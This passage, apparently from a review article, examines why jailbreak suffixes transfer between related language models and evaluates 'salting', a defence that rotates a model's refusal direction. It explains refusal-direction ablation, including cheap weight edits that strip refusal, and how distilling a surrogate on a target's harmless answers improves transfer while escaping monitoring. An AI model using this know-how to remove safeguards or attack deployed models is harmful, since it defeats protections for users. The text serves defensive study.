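The study is an imperfect guide to commercial products. The two copies of each raw model were trained on the same examples in a different order, so they were far more alike than a bank's assistant and a coding tool would be. The prompts came from public test sets, and none was optimised on one of the models as GCG prompts are. The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled results by hand for four of the models, and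 these labels still showed an advantage from a shared raw model, though a somewhat smaller one.

### Larger and newer models

The largest models in any of these inheritance tests have 70 billion parameters. Using PGP, Tan and colleagues obtained a TSR of 56 to 64% on derivatives of Llama 2 70B and 52 to 58% on derivatives of Llama 3 70B. The average for Llama 2 derivatives falls with size, from 69.6% at 7 billion parameters to 62.6% at 13 billion and 59.2% at 70 billion. This may only mean that the larger base models are harder to jailbreak, which cannot be ruled out because the researchers do not report PGP's results on the 70-billion-parameter bases. They also made these derivatives with LoRA alone, and acknowledge that full fine-tuning at this size might give a different result.

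A follow-up by Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, extends the finding to models that combine the weights of several others. They merged fine-tuned models from the same base, prepared suffixes on one merged model, and tested them on another that had no component models in common with the first. They report consistently high transfer, but their "TSR" counts success on the target alone, so it differs from the original measure. The study is not an independent replication, because the two research groups overlap, and all six of its base models are among the eight in the original experiment.

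Evidence on newer models is indirect. In *JailBound*, Qwen3.5 9B was among the easiest targets for prompts prepared on Qwen2.5 14B, but Vicuna and OpenChat, which come from other developers, were too. The closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic were the hardest. No independent group appears to have repeated the matched-base experiment on chat models released in 2025 or 2026.

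## Why one prompt works on related models

A lightly fine-tuned model behaves much like its base, but this similarity doesn't explain why some jailbreaks still work after fine-tuning and others fail, or why some work on models that don't share a base. To explain this, researchers have studied the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each of its vectors contains 4,096 numbers. The vector at the prompt's last token is especially informative because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. Researchers can treat these vectors as points in a 4,096-dimensional space and compare the positions of different prompts.

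Some of the evidence is correlational. Jailbreak prompts transfer more when their internal representations fall in a certain region, or when the two models represent prompts similarly. Other evidence comes from experiments that change the activations or the model and check whether behaviour changes. These experiments are convincing for refusal, but those on transfer usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected transfer.

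### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

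The vector r points from the model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average activation on harmful ones. Each layer and token position gives a different vector, so the researchers tested the candidates on further prompts. They kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least, and called it the *refusal direction*.

To remove the direction from a model, they took each activation x and subtracted the part that lies along r:

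x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. In two dimensions, if r̂ is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

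An owner of the weights can also edit them so that the model never produces the direction. This cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. In the largest model of each family, the edit changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic by at most 1.5 points, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

The edit's effect varied. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, but with 79.9% when it didn't. Llama 2 can evidently still refuse without the direction if its system prompt encourages it to.

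These experiments intervene on the activations, so they are good evidence that the direction influences refusal. It is less clear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues note that it could be "harm" or "danger". They also note that the finding may not extend to larger proprietary models. Researchers still use the method on newer open models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and again checks it by adding and removing it.

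### More than one direction

Averaging produces one vector per layer and position, so it cannot show whether other vectors would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used training to find refusal directions. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and removing it caused compliance while barely changing answers to harmless requests.

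Researchers have found cones of directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each cone consists of all the mixtures of a few vectors at right angles to one another, in any proportions but without subtracting any. Every mixture works as a refusal direction. The researchers also found directions that stay unaffected when one of the others is removed. Being at right angles does not guarantee this, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

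*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after training it to refuse jailbreaks. The training cut the average harmfulness of its answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. One dominant direction in the change in activations predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and some of these strengthened the dominant direction. When the researchers deleted the words that triggered the smaller directions, the model refused less often, even though the request was still harmful. The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the way jailbreaks are framed.

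*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what happens when only one direction changes. Its authors computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

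Adding any one of the directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing them gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused.

| Model | General safety direction removed | Most effective single direction removed | Direction averaged over all 11 kinds removed |
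|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.5 | 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8 | 14.1 | 81.1 |

The low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues, or with another finding by Joad and colleagues that removing the general safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds. The mix of requests may explain part of the discrepancy, since even without that direction the model still refused 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

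Even so, all three studies suggest that a defence should not rely on moving a single direction, because a jailbreak that suppresses refusal in another way could still work.

### What a working prompt does to the activations

If refusal depends on these directions, a jailbreak should weaken them. Arditi and colleagues tested this on Qwen 1.8B by running 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with one suffix known to work, and with random suffixes of the same length. The working suffix lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes left it high.

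An attention head is a component that copies information from one token's vector to another's. With the working suffix in place, the eight heads that contributed most to the direction copied less information from the harmful request and more from the suffix.

One suffix on one small model is little to go on. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement at scale on four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each of 100 harmful requests they ran the suffix attack GCG 100 times, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and they tested every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each combination they calculated how far the suffix moved the activation a away from the refusal direction:

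push = a(request) · r − a(request with suffix) · r

Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. In a regression that also included two other features, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. How similar two requests were in meaning hardly affected whether a suffix found for one would work on the other. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how far the request extended along the refusal direction without a suffix.

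These figures concern transfer between requests on a single model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues tested only one pair, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B, and neither derives from the other. Push again predicted success when suffixes were transferred from Llama to Qwen. Too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama to show any relationship.

They then tried to use the correlation to improve attacks. When they changed GCG on Llama 3.2 1B to favour suffixes with a larger push, its success rate across requests rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, and fell to about 1% at two others. Rewording the requests to align less with the refusal direction also helped only a little, with correlations of −0.08 and −0.18 between the change in alignment and the change in success. Push is therefore much more useful for predicting which suffixes will work than for making better ones,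 at least with the methods they tried.

Tan and colleagues took jailbreak prompts made on a base model, recorded the base model's activations, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict which prompts would also work on derived models. They tested it on a derived model not used in training. For derivatives of Llama 2 7B, the classifier was correct about 75% of the time or more when it used activations from roughly the 15th layer onwards. It did about as well when the new derivative had been fine-tuned on mathematics and the derivatives used in training had been fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

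How impressive 75% accuracy is depends on the mix of prompts. In the main experiment, 24.4% of GCG prompts transferred from Llama 2 7B to its derivatives. If the classifier faced the same mix, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time. If half the prompts transferred, 75% would be considerably better than chance.

To explain the result, Tan and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may leave intact the part of activation space that handles safety, so a prompt that moves the activations out of that part in the base model does the same in a derivative. This is plausible, but the classifier's accuracy cannot confirm it. The success of their attack PGP, which uses the classifier's directions to construct prompts, cannot confirm it either, because PGP also searches differently from GCG.

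### Measuring how alike two models are

These experiments look at individual prompts. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares whole models and tests whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent prompts in similar ways. It covers 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 pairs if each direction of transfer counts separately.

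The study applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of the ten scores, and its *success* is the highest. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

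To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and took the last token's activation four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest. Each entry is a link from one prompt to another, and the similarity of two models is the share of links they have in common:

similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in at least one of them

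Suppose there are just four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a birthday poem and a birthday song, and each links only to its nearest neighbour. In model A, the two recipes link to each other, and so do the poem and the song. Model B is the same except that the poem links to the cake recipe instead. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

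This measure can compare models whose vectors have different lengths, and rotating or uniformly stretching the space does not change it. It also should not depend much on how the models handle refusals, because the prompts are harmless.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their score is the probability that a random prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the scores for the two directions of transfer.

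Pairs with high similarity never had low scores, while scores for pairs with low similarity varied widely and were sometimes high. The relationship was much tighter among models with 14 billion parameters or more, which the paper takes as a sign that it strengthens with scale. The evidence for that trend is thin, because only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

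### Where the correlation reverses

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar relationship within model families and the opposite one between families. They measured similarity mainly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes a set of prompts and compares how similar each pair is inside one model with how similar the same pair is inside the other. It is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

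The table gives rank correlations between CKA on harmful prompts and the success rate of GCG prompts sent from one model to another, using 13 models in three groups. It also gives results for three other measures of similarity. A correlation of +1 means that ranking the pairs of models by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by transfer success, and −1 means that the order is exactly reversed.

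| Similarity measure | Pairs within a family | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.910 | −0.336 |
| Variance explained | +0.722 | −0.509 |
| Representational similarity analysis | +0.739 | −0.685 |
| Distance ratio | +0.571 | −0.298 |

More similar models shared more jailbreaks within families but fewer between families. Each relationship had the same direction under all four similarity measures, so a quirk of CKA cannot be the cause.

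The exact value of +0.910 deserves little weight, though. The sample is small, with just 22 pairs within families if the 13 models were spread evenly over the three groups. These pairs also overlap, since every model belongs to several, and Wertheizer and colleagues excluded some models as outliers.

The negative correlation may be compatible with the upward trend that Angell and colleagues found, because they analysed all their pairs together. Models from the same family are probably more similar and also share more jailbreaks. That alone would produce an upward trend overall, even if similarity had no effect, or a negative one, among unrelated models. The wide scatter they found among dissimilar pairs is consistent with this explanation.

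They also measured a different outcome. A success rate depends heavily on how easily the target breaks, so a few weak targets that are very unlike the other models could produce a negative correlation across families. Angell and colleagues' score depends less on how easily the target breaks, because it measures whether strong prompts do better than weak ones on the same target.

The choice of prompts might also matter. Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity on harmful prompts. Two unrelated models with thorough safety training may treat harmful prompts similarly and also resist attacks, so high similarity would go with low transfer. Measuring similarity on harmless prompts should largely avoid this. The studies also used different attacks and layers, and only a comparison on the same models and prompts could show which difference is responsible.

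Salting concerns pairs of models from the same family, and the two studies agree on those pairs. But related models also share weights, training data and often refusal training, any of which could cause both the similarity and the transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence on their finding that pushes a model's activations away from another model's. It reduced transfer to 1.1% or less, but it also trains the model to refuse, so the change in activations may not explain the whole reduction.

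### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues also tried changing the similarity between models through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher was the target, and the student was the attacker's *surrogate*, a model the attacker holds and uses as a stand-in for the target.

The training data were the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. They never sent the teacher a harmful request, so someone monitoring the teacher would have seen only ordinary questions.

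They distilled three pairs of models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B. In the Gemma pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models' lists of 100 neighbours had about 59 in common per prompt, up from about 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation within a family hardly changed similarity, perhaps because it was already near its limit.

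After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and new GCG prompts optimised on the student. An attacker can therefore improve a surrogate by training it only on the target's harmless answers, even if the two models come from different families.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the student and transfer rose. It is less clear that the added similarity caused the rise. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest the curves differ because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. Training on the teacher's answers also changes the student's style and knowledge, so the natural comparison would be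 a student trained on an unrelated model's answers.

The measure of transfer may also mislead, at least for the fixed prompts. It averages success on the teacher over the prompts that are strong on the student, and this group can change as training proceeds. If distillation made the student harder to jailbreak, fewer and better prompts would qualify, and the average would rise even if no prompt worked better on the teacher than before.

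### Why text transfers when internal attacks do not

Models with the same behaviour can have quite different activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show what this means for attacks by comparing two simplified networks. The first turns an input x into internal numbers φ(x) and computes its output from them with a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

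The second network uses transformed internal numbers, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. Its weights, Qᵀw, undo the transformation, so it gives the same output as the first network for every input. Any change to the input that fools one network therefore also fools the other.

An attacker who can reach inside a network could add a vector δ to the internal numbers instead of changing the input. This would shift the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which may be quite different. For example, in two dimensions, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first network's output shifts by 1 and the second's does not change.

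Gupta and colleagues prove that, for a random rotation, the effect on the second network is equally likely to go the right way or the wrong way. Its expected size, relative to the effect on the first network, is about √(2 ÷ (πH)), where H is the count of internal numbers. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096, that is roughly 1.2%.

Experiments on real models, which are more complicated, showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images transferred well between classifiers, but changes to the classifiers' internal numbers mostly did not. The researchers then attacked eight language models with soft prompts, sequences of 80 optimised vectors that go directly into the model and don't correspond to words. These prompts broke the models they were made for but had little effect on most others, although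 they did transfer between models with closely aligned activations.

The researchers also prepared GCG suffixes on pairs of models that accept both images and text, and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. There was some sign that the suffixes transferred better to models built on the same language model, while sharing the image-processing component made little difference. Text jailbreaks apparently depend on the underlying language model, as one would expect if they are inherited from it.

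The same reasoning limits what a salt can do. Suppose a deployer rotated all of a model's activations and adjusted the weights to compensate. Vectors prepared on the original model would stop working, but chatbot users send text, and the altered model would answer every prompt, including every jailbreak, as before. The nearest-neighbour measure and CKA both ignore rotations, so they would correctly rate the two copies as identical. A salt can therefore stop precomputed jailbreaks only by changing how the model responds to them.

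## Salting by rotating the refusal direction

The Sophos method is meant to change how a model responds to stored jailbreaks by changing how it represents refusal internally. Vörös presented it in October 2025 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) announced the talk as "LLM Salting: From Rainbow Tables to Jailbreaks". The deployer fine-tunes a model so that it still refuses harmful requests, but with different activations. A suffix optimised to suppress the old activations should then have little effect on the new ones.

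### The training procedure

The deployer starts with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and finds its refusal direction, r*, using the averaging method of Arditi and colleagues. Vörös chose the layers where activations on refused prompts aligned most closely with r*, which were layers 16 to 20 of 32 in both models he studied.

The training data are 90% ordinary conversations with a helpful assistant, taken from a public dataset, and 10% harmful requests from AdvBench, which Tan and colleagues also used. Training on both is meant to keep the model helpful while reinforcing its refusals.

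Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Salting adds a second term to the usual loss. In the simplest form that fits Vörös's description, it is:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of cos(x, r*)

The usual term, cross-entropy, falls as the model assigns more probability to the answers in the training data. For harmful requests, those answers are refusals. In the new term, x is the model's activation at one of the five layers, and the average covers only harmful prompts. The cosine ranges from 1, when x and r* point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. The weight λ determines how much the new term contributes to the loss.

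Suppose λ is 1 and, on the harmful prompts, the cross-entropy is 0.5 and the average cosine is 0.6, so the loss is 1.1. If training turns the activations until the average cosine is −0.2 and the model is still as likely to refuse, the loss falls to 0.3. If turning the activations made refusals less likely, the cross-entropy would rise and offset some of that reduction. The two terms together therefore favour a model that, in Vörös's phrase, learns to "refuse differently".

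A penalty on the cosine itself is lowest when the activations point directly away from r*, at 180 degrees, while a penalty on its square would be lowest at 90 degrees. Vörös suggests that his salt "effectively inverts" the refusal direction, which fits a penalty on the cosine better. This is hard to reconcile with the Sophos announcement, which calls the change a "small, targeted rotation", because an inversion is the largest possible rotation.

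### An illustration in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the angle. A harmful request scores 4 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses anything that scores above 1. A stored suffix subtracts 4 along that direction, so the score falls to 0 and the model complies.

Now the deployer turns the refusal direction by an angle t. The request still scores 4 along the new direction, because training has preserved the refusal, but the suffix still pushes along the old one. Only the part of the push that lies along the new direction counts:

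score = 4 − 4 cos(t)

After a rotation of 30 degrees, the score is 0.54 and the model still complies. The model starts to refuse at about 41 degrees, where the score reaches 1. At 60 degrees the score is 2. At 180 degrees the suffix adds to the refusal instead of reducing it, and the score is 8.

Suffixes also differ in strength, so the table repeats the calculation for one that barely worked on the original model (a push of 3.1) and a much stronger one (a push of 7).

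| Turn of the refusal direction | Score with a push of 3.1 | Score with a push of 4 | Score with a push of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 (complies) | 0.00 (complies) | −3.00 (complies) |
| 30° | 1.32 (refuses) | 0.54 (complies) | −2.06 (complies) |
| 60° | 2.45 (refuses) | 2.00 (refuses) | 0.50 (complies) |
| 90° | 4.00 (refuses) | 4.00 (refuses) | 4.00 (refuses) |
| 180° | 7.10 (refuses) | 8.00 (refuses) | 11.00 (refuses) |

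Rotating the refusal direction by a small angle disables the weakest suffixes. If a search stops as soon as it finds a suffix that works, many of its suffixes will be weak, so testing with them may overstate how well a salt works against stronger prompts. At 90 degrees or more, pushing along the old direction doesn't help the attacker, however strong the push. But a new suffix prepared on the salted model would push along the new direction and bring the score back to 0 at any angle.

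This assumes that the suffix keeps pushing in the same direction while the refusal direction rotates. If fine-tuning rotated both together, the stored suffix would still bring the score to 0, much as the rotated networks of Gupta and colleagues give the same outputs as before. A real model also has thousands of dimensions, and Joad and colleagues found that it refuses different kinds of request along different directions.

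### Results on stored GCG prompts

Vörös tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B. For each model, he sent 300 prompts from the suffix attack GCG, all of which had worked on the original, unchanged to three altered versions. One was fine-tuned with the new salting term in its loss, another had ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, and the third had a different system prompt.

On Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning and changed system prompts left about 40 to 60% of the jailbreaks working, while salting left 2.75%. On Vicuna, salting left 1.35% working, and Vörös describes the overall pattern as similar.

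The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is the most useful part of the experiment. Both fine-tuned models were trained on the same harmful requests and refusals, so extra refusal training cannot explain the difference between them. The ordinary fine-tuned model is also a fairer baseline than the original model, where the jailbreak success rate was 100% because the prompts were chosen for having worked there. Salting cut the success rate to about a thirty-sixth of the original rate, and to about a fifteenth to a twenty-second of the rates left by the other changes.

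The figure for ordinary fine-tuning is credible because Tan and colleagues found a very similar result. After they fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on other data, about 54% of the GCG prompts that had worked on the base model still worked.

The exact rates for salting are less certain. 2.75% of 300 prompts is 8.25, which isn't a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several runs or leave out a few prompts. If about 8 prompts worked on Llama 2 and 4 on Vicuna, the 95% confidence intervals would be 1.4 to 5.2% and 0.5 to 3.4%, so the two models may not really differ. The difference between 8 prompts and the 120 to 180 that still worked after the other changes is far too large to be chance.

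A bigger problem is that the training and test requests both come from AdvBench, and Vörös does not report keeping them separate. If the two sets overlap, the salting term turned the activations on some of the test requests during training. The model might represent other harmful requests much as before, and stored jailbreaks for those might still work. The control, ordinary fine-tuning, does not rule this out because it has no term that turns activations. A test on requests from a different list would settle the question.

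The choice of attack also favours the defence. GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, and there are simpler ways to stop them, such as a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts whose text is too improbable according to a language model. Peng and colleagues note that such filters sometimes block legitimate prompts, and that AutoDAN, an attack that writes plausible sentences, can get past them. Salting would be more valuable if it stopped readable jailbreaks, including the templates people share online, but Vörös leaves AutoDAN and other attacks to future work. He recommends using salting together with filters.

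### Why the stored prompts failed

Vörös tracked the cosine similarity between the model's activations and r* at layer 16 during training. It stayed high under ordinary fine-tuning and fell under salting, so the new loss term evidently had its intended effect on the activations. He concludes that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb the features that jailbreaks exploit.

But ordinary fine-tuning disabled roughly half the stored prompts while leaving this similarity almost unchanged, so prompts can stop working for reasons unrelated to rotating the refusal direction. Some of these reasons probably apply to the salted model too, perhaps more strongly if the extra term changed the weights more overall. A useful control would penalise alignment with a randomly chosen direction at the same five layers. If about half the prompts still worked after that and only 3% still worked after salting,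 the difference would have to come from the choice of the refusal direction.

A lower similarity to r* also doesn't show where the new refusal direction lies, or whether there is a single one. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the averaging on the salted model, measure the angle between the old and new directions, and then check that removing the new direction stops the model from refusing. Vörös doesn't report this angle, so it is unclear which row of the illustration his models resemble.

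He also compared harmful requests with and without GCG suffixes, but his text and the graph's caption give conflicting results. According to the text, the suffixes lower the similarity to r* in the original model, making the activations look more like those of harmless prompts. According to the caption, prompts with suffixes become more like harmful prompts in the deeper layers and converge on activations that trigger refusal.

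The text is more plausible than the caption, because Ball and colleagues found that suffixes work better the further they push activations away from the refusal direction. Both could be partly right if the similarity falls in the middle layers and rises again later. If the caption were right for the layers that control refusal, Vörös's explanation would not work, because the suffixes would already be pushing towards refusal in a model that complies.

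He hypothesises that salting inverts the refusal direction, so a push that once reduced refusal now increases it (the 180-degree row of the illustration). The low attack success rate on the salted model is consistent with this, but a 90-degree turn or a general disruption that made all the suffixes ineffective would also explain it. Measuring how the suffixes affect refusal could distinguish between these explanations. If salting inverts the direction, adding a stored suffix to a request should make the refusal more confident, whereas after a 90-degree turn the suffix should make no difference.

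### Effects on harmless requests

To check whether salting damages the models, Vörös used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The salted Llama 2 scored 46.8% and the salted Vicuna 49.2%, and he reports no statistically detectable difference from the unsalted models. With that many questions, sampling error is about 0.8 points either way, so any serious loss of knowledge would probably have lowered the scores noticeably.

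MMLU would not reveal over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. The software Vörös used normally scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. A model could score well and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question contains the word "kill". Vörös does not report testing the salted models on such borderline requests or measuring how often they refuse ordinary ones.

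Over-refusal is a particular concern if salting inverts the refusal direction. Vörös reports that, in the original model, activations on harmful prompts aligned positively with r* and those on harmless prompts aligned negatively. Reversing the alignment for harmful prompts would move their activations towards where those for harmless prompts used to be. The model would then have to distinguish the two in some other way, or move the activations for harmless prompts as well.

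Fine-tuning on a large majority of ordinary conversations should help the model avoid refusing harmless requests, at least ones like those in the conversations. Requests that only sound dangerous are less common in that data, so they would be the natural ones to check for mistakes. Over-refusal would also make the security result less impressive, since a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more of everything. Peng and colleagues warn in their survey that safety training often causes over-refusal, yet they say salting causes no loss of usefulness, apparently based on the Sophos results.

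### Whether two salted copies differ

A password salt must be unpredictable and unique to each user, according to *System Password Security* (2025). Sophos says that attackers would have to recompute their jailbreaks for each salted copy of a language model. The published experiment does not test this, because it only tried jailbreaks from an original model on a salted one, not jailbreaks from one salted model on another.

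The procedure gives some reason for doubt because it has no random key. Two companies that start from the same model and follow the same recipe will compute nearly the same r*, and the loss will push both their models away from it. If training could move activations freely, the quickest way to lower the cosine would be to turn each activation directly away from r*, and both models would end up with nearly the same activations. In practice, training changes activations only through the weights, so the order of the data and other accidents will introduce some differences, though nobody has measured how large they are.

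The illustration can be extended to show what the differences would have to look like. Let r̂ be the old direction with length 1. Two copies, A and B, both turn away from it by an angle t, but A turns towards a direction a and B towards a direction b, each of length 1 and at right angles to r̂:

new direction of A = cos(t) r̂ + sin(t) a

new direction of B = cos(t) r̂ + sin(t) b

An attacker who prepares a suffix on copy A gets one that pushes 4 along A's new direction. On copy B the request then scores:

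score on B = 4 − 4 × [cos²(t) + sin²(t) (a · b)]

If both copies turn the same way, a · b is 1 and the score is 0 at every angle, so every jailbreak for A works on B. If each deployer picks its direction at random from the thousands available, a · b will be close to 0, typically about 0.016 above or below it for activations of 4,096 numbers. The score is then approximately 4 sin²(t).

| Turn away from the old direction | Suffix from the original model | Suffix from a copy turned the same way | Suffix from a copy turned in a random direction |
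|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2.00 (refuses) | 0 (complies) | 3.00 (refuses) |
| 90° | 4.00 (refuses) | 0 (complies) | 4.00 (refuses) |
| 120° | 6.00 (refuses) | 0 (complies) | 3.00 (refuses) |
| 160° | 7.76 (refuses) | 0 (complies) | 0.47 (complies) |
| 180° | 8.00 (refuses) | 0 (complies) | 0.00 (complies) |

Choosing the rotation at random does not help near 180 degrees, because only one direction is exactly opposite r̂. The inversion that Vörös proposes would therefore give the most protection against prompts from the original model but the least variety among salted copies. In this simplified picture, a turn of about 90 degrees towards a secret random direction would be a better salt. A deployer might try to train this by rewarding alignment with the secret direction as well as penalising alignment with r*. It is unclear whether the model would still refuse reliably after such training,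 or whether this simple geometry would hold for real suffixes.

Evidence from unsalted models also suggests that incidental differences in training are not enough to make models fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues' paired models, which differed only in the order of their safety examples, failed on almost the same prompts. Two deployers who salt the same model with the same public data could end up with copies that are about as similar. This comparison is indirect because the safety training in that study contained no salting term.

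Measuring the angle between two refusal directions would not settle the matter either. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues removed one model's refusal direction from a model produced by a separate training run. This had almost no effect. On average, the models failed to refuse 48.2% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 48.9% when nothing was removed.

The researchers then found the rotation that best matched the first model's activations to the second's, and rotated the direction accordingly before removing it. The rate rose to 93.8%, close to the 96.3% they got by removing the second model's own direction. A deliberately mismatched rotation gave only 53.8%. The first two rates may be close partly because removing even a roughly correct direction can bring the rate near its maximum.

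So the two models represented refusal in much the same way, but in different coordinates. Their refusal directions would have seemed unrelated to someone who compared them without applying the rotation. Yet separately trained models in the same study shared about 60% of their reliable jailbreaks. Two salted copies could likewise have refusal directions at a wide angle to each other and still comply with the same prompts.

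A convincing test of salting has to use jailbreak prompts. Researchers could salt the same base model several times, prepare jailbreaks on each salted copy and send them unchanged to the others. Ten copies would give 90 source-target pairs, enough to show whether some pairs are much more alike than others. For comparison, researchers would repeat the test with ten copies that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. If, for example, half the jailbreaks carried over between ordinary copies but only 3% did between salted ones, salting would have created real variety among the copies.

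If most jailbreaks developed on one salted copy also worked on others, salting would still stop the jailbreaks that people had already collected for the original model. But an attacker who obtained one salted copy, or made one by following the published method, could develop a new set to use against all the others.

### Publication and replication

Researchers at Sophos, which sells security products, carried out the study. CAMLIS (2025) accepted talks based on either a full paper or an extended abstract, and only full papers went through a further review for the proceedings. The salting work is not among the 14 papers in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, so the main public account is the company's article of 24 October 2025, in which Vörös describes the method and results.

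No one appears to have independently replicated the results. Peng and colleagues present salting as a promising defence that needs minimal computation, but their survey does not test it. The closest corroboration is the success of a related defence by Wertheizer and colleagues, but that defence uses a different loss, so its success supports the general approach more than this particular method.

Repeating the Sophos experiment should be fairly easy. Both models and both sources of training data are public, the models are small, and GCG has been available since 2023. With little extra work, a replication could add a second list of harmful requests, a test of over-refusal and a second salted copy of each model.

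## What happens when the attacker adapts

Vörös tested his salt with prompts prepared before the salt existed. An *adaptive attacker* knows how a defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. How far an attacker can adapt depends on whether they have only old prompts, or also know the salting method, can query the salted model, or have its weights.

Designers of jailbreak defences have often underestimated adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tuned general search methods to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. The 12 did not include salting, but the result suggests that a low success rate for old prompts is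 weak evidence of how well a defence will resist new ones.

### Stored prompts only

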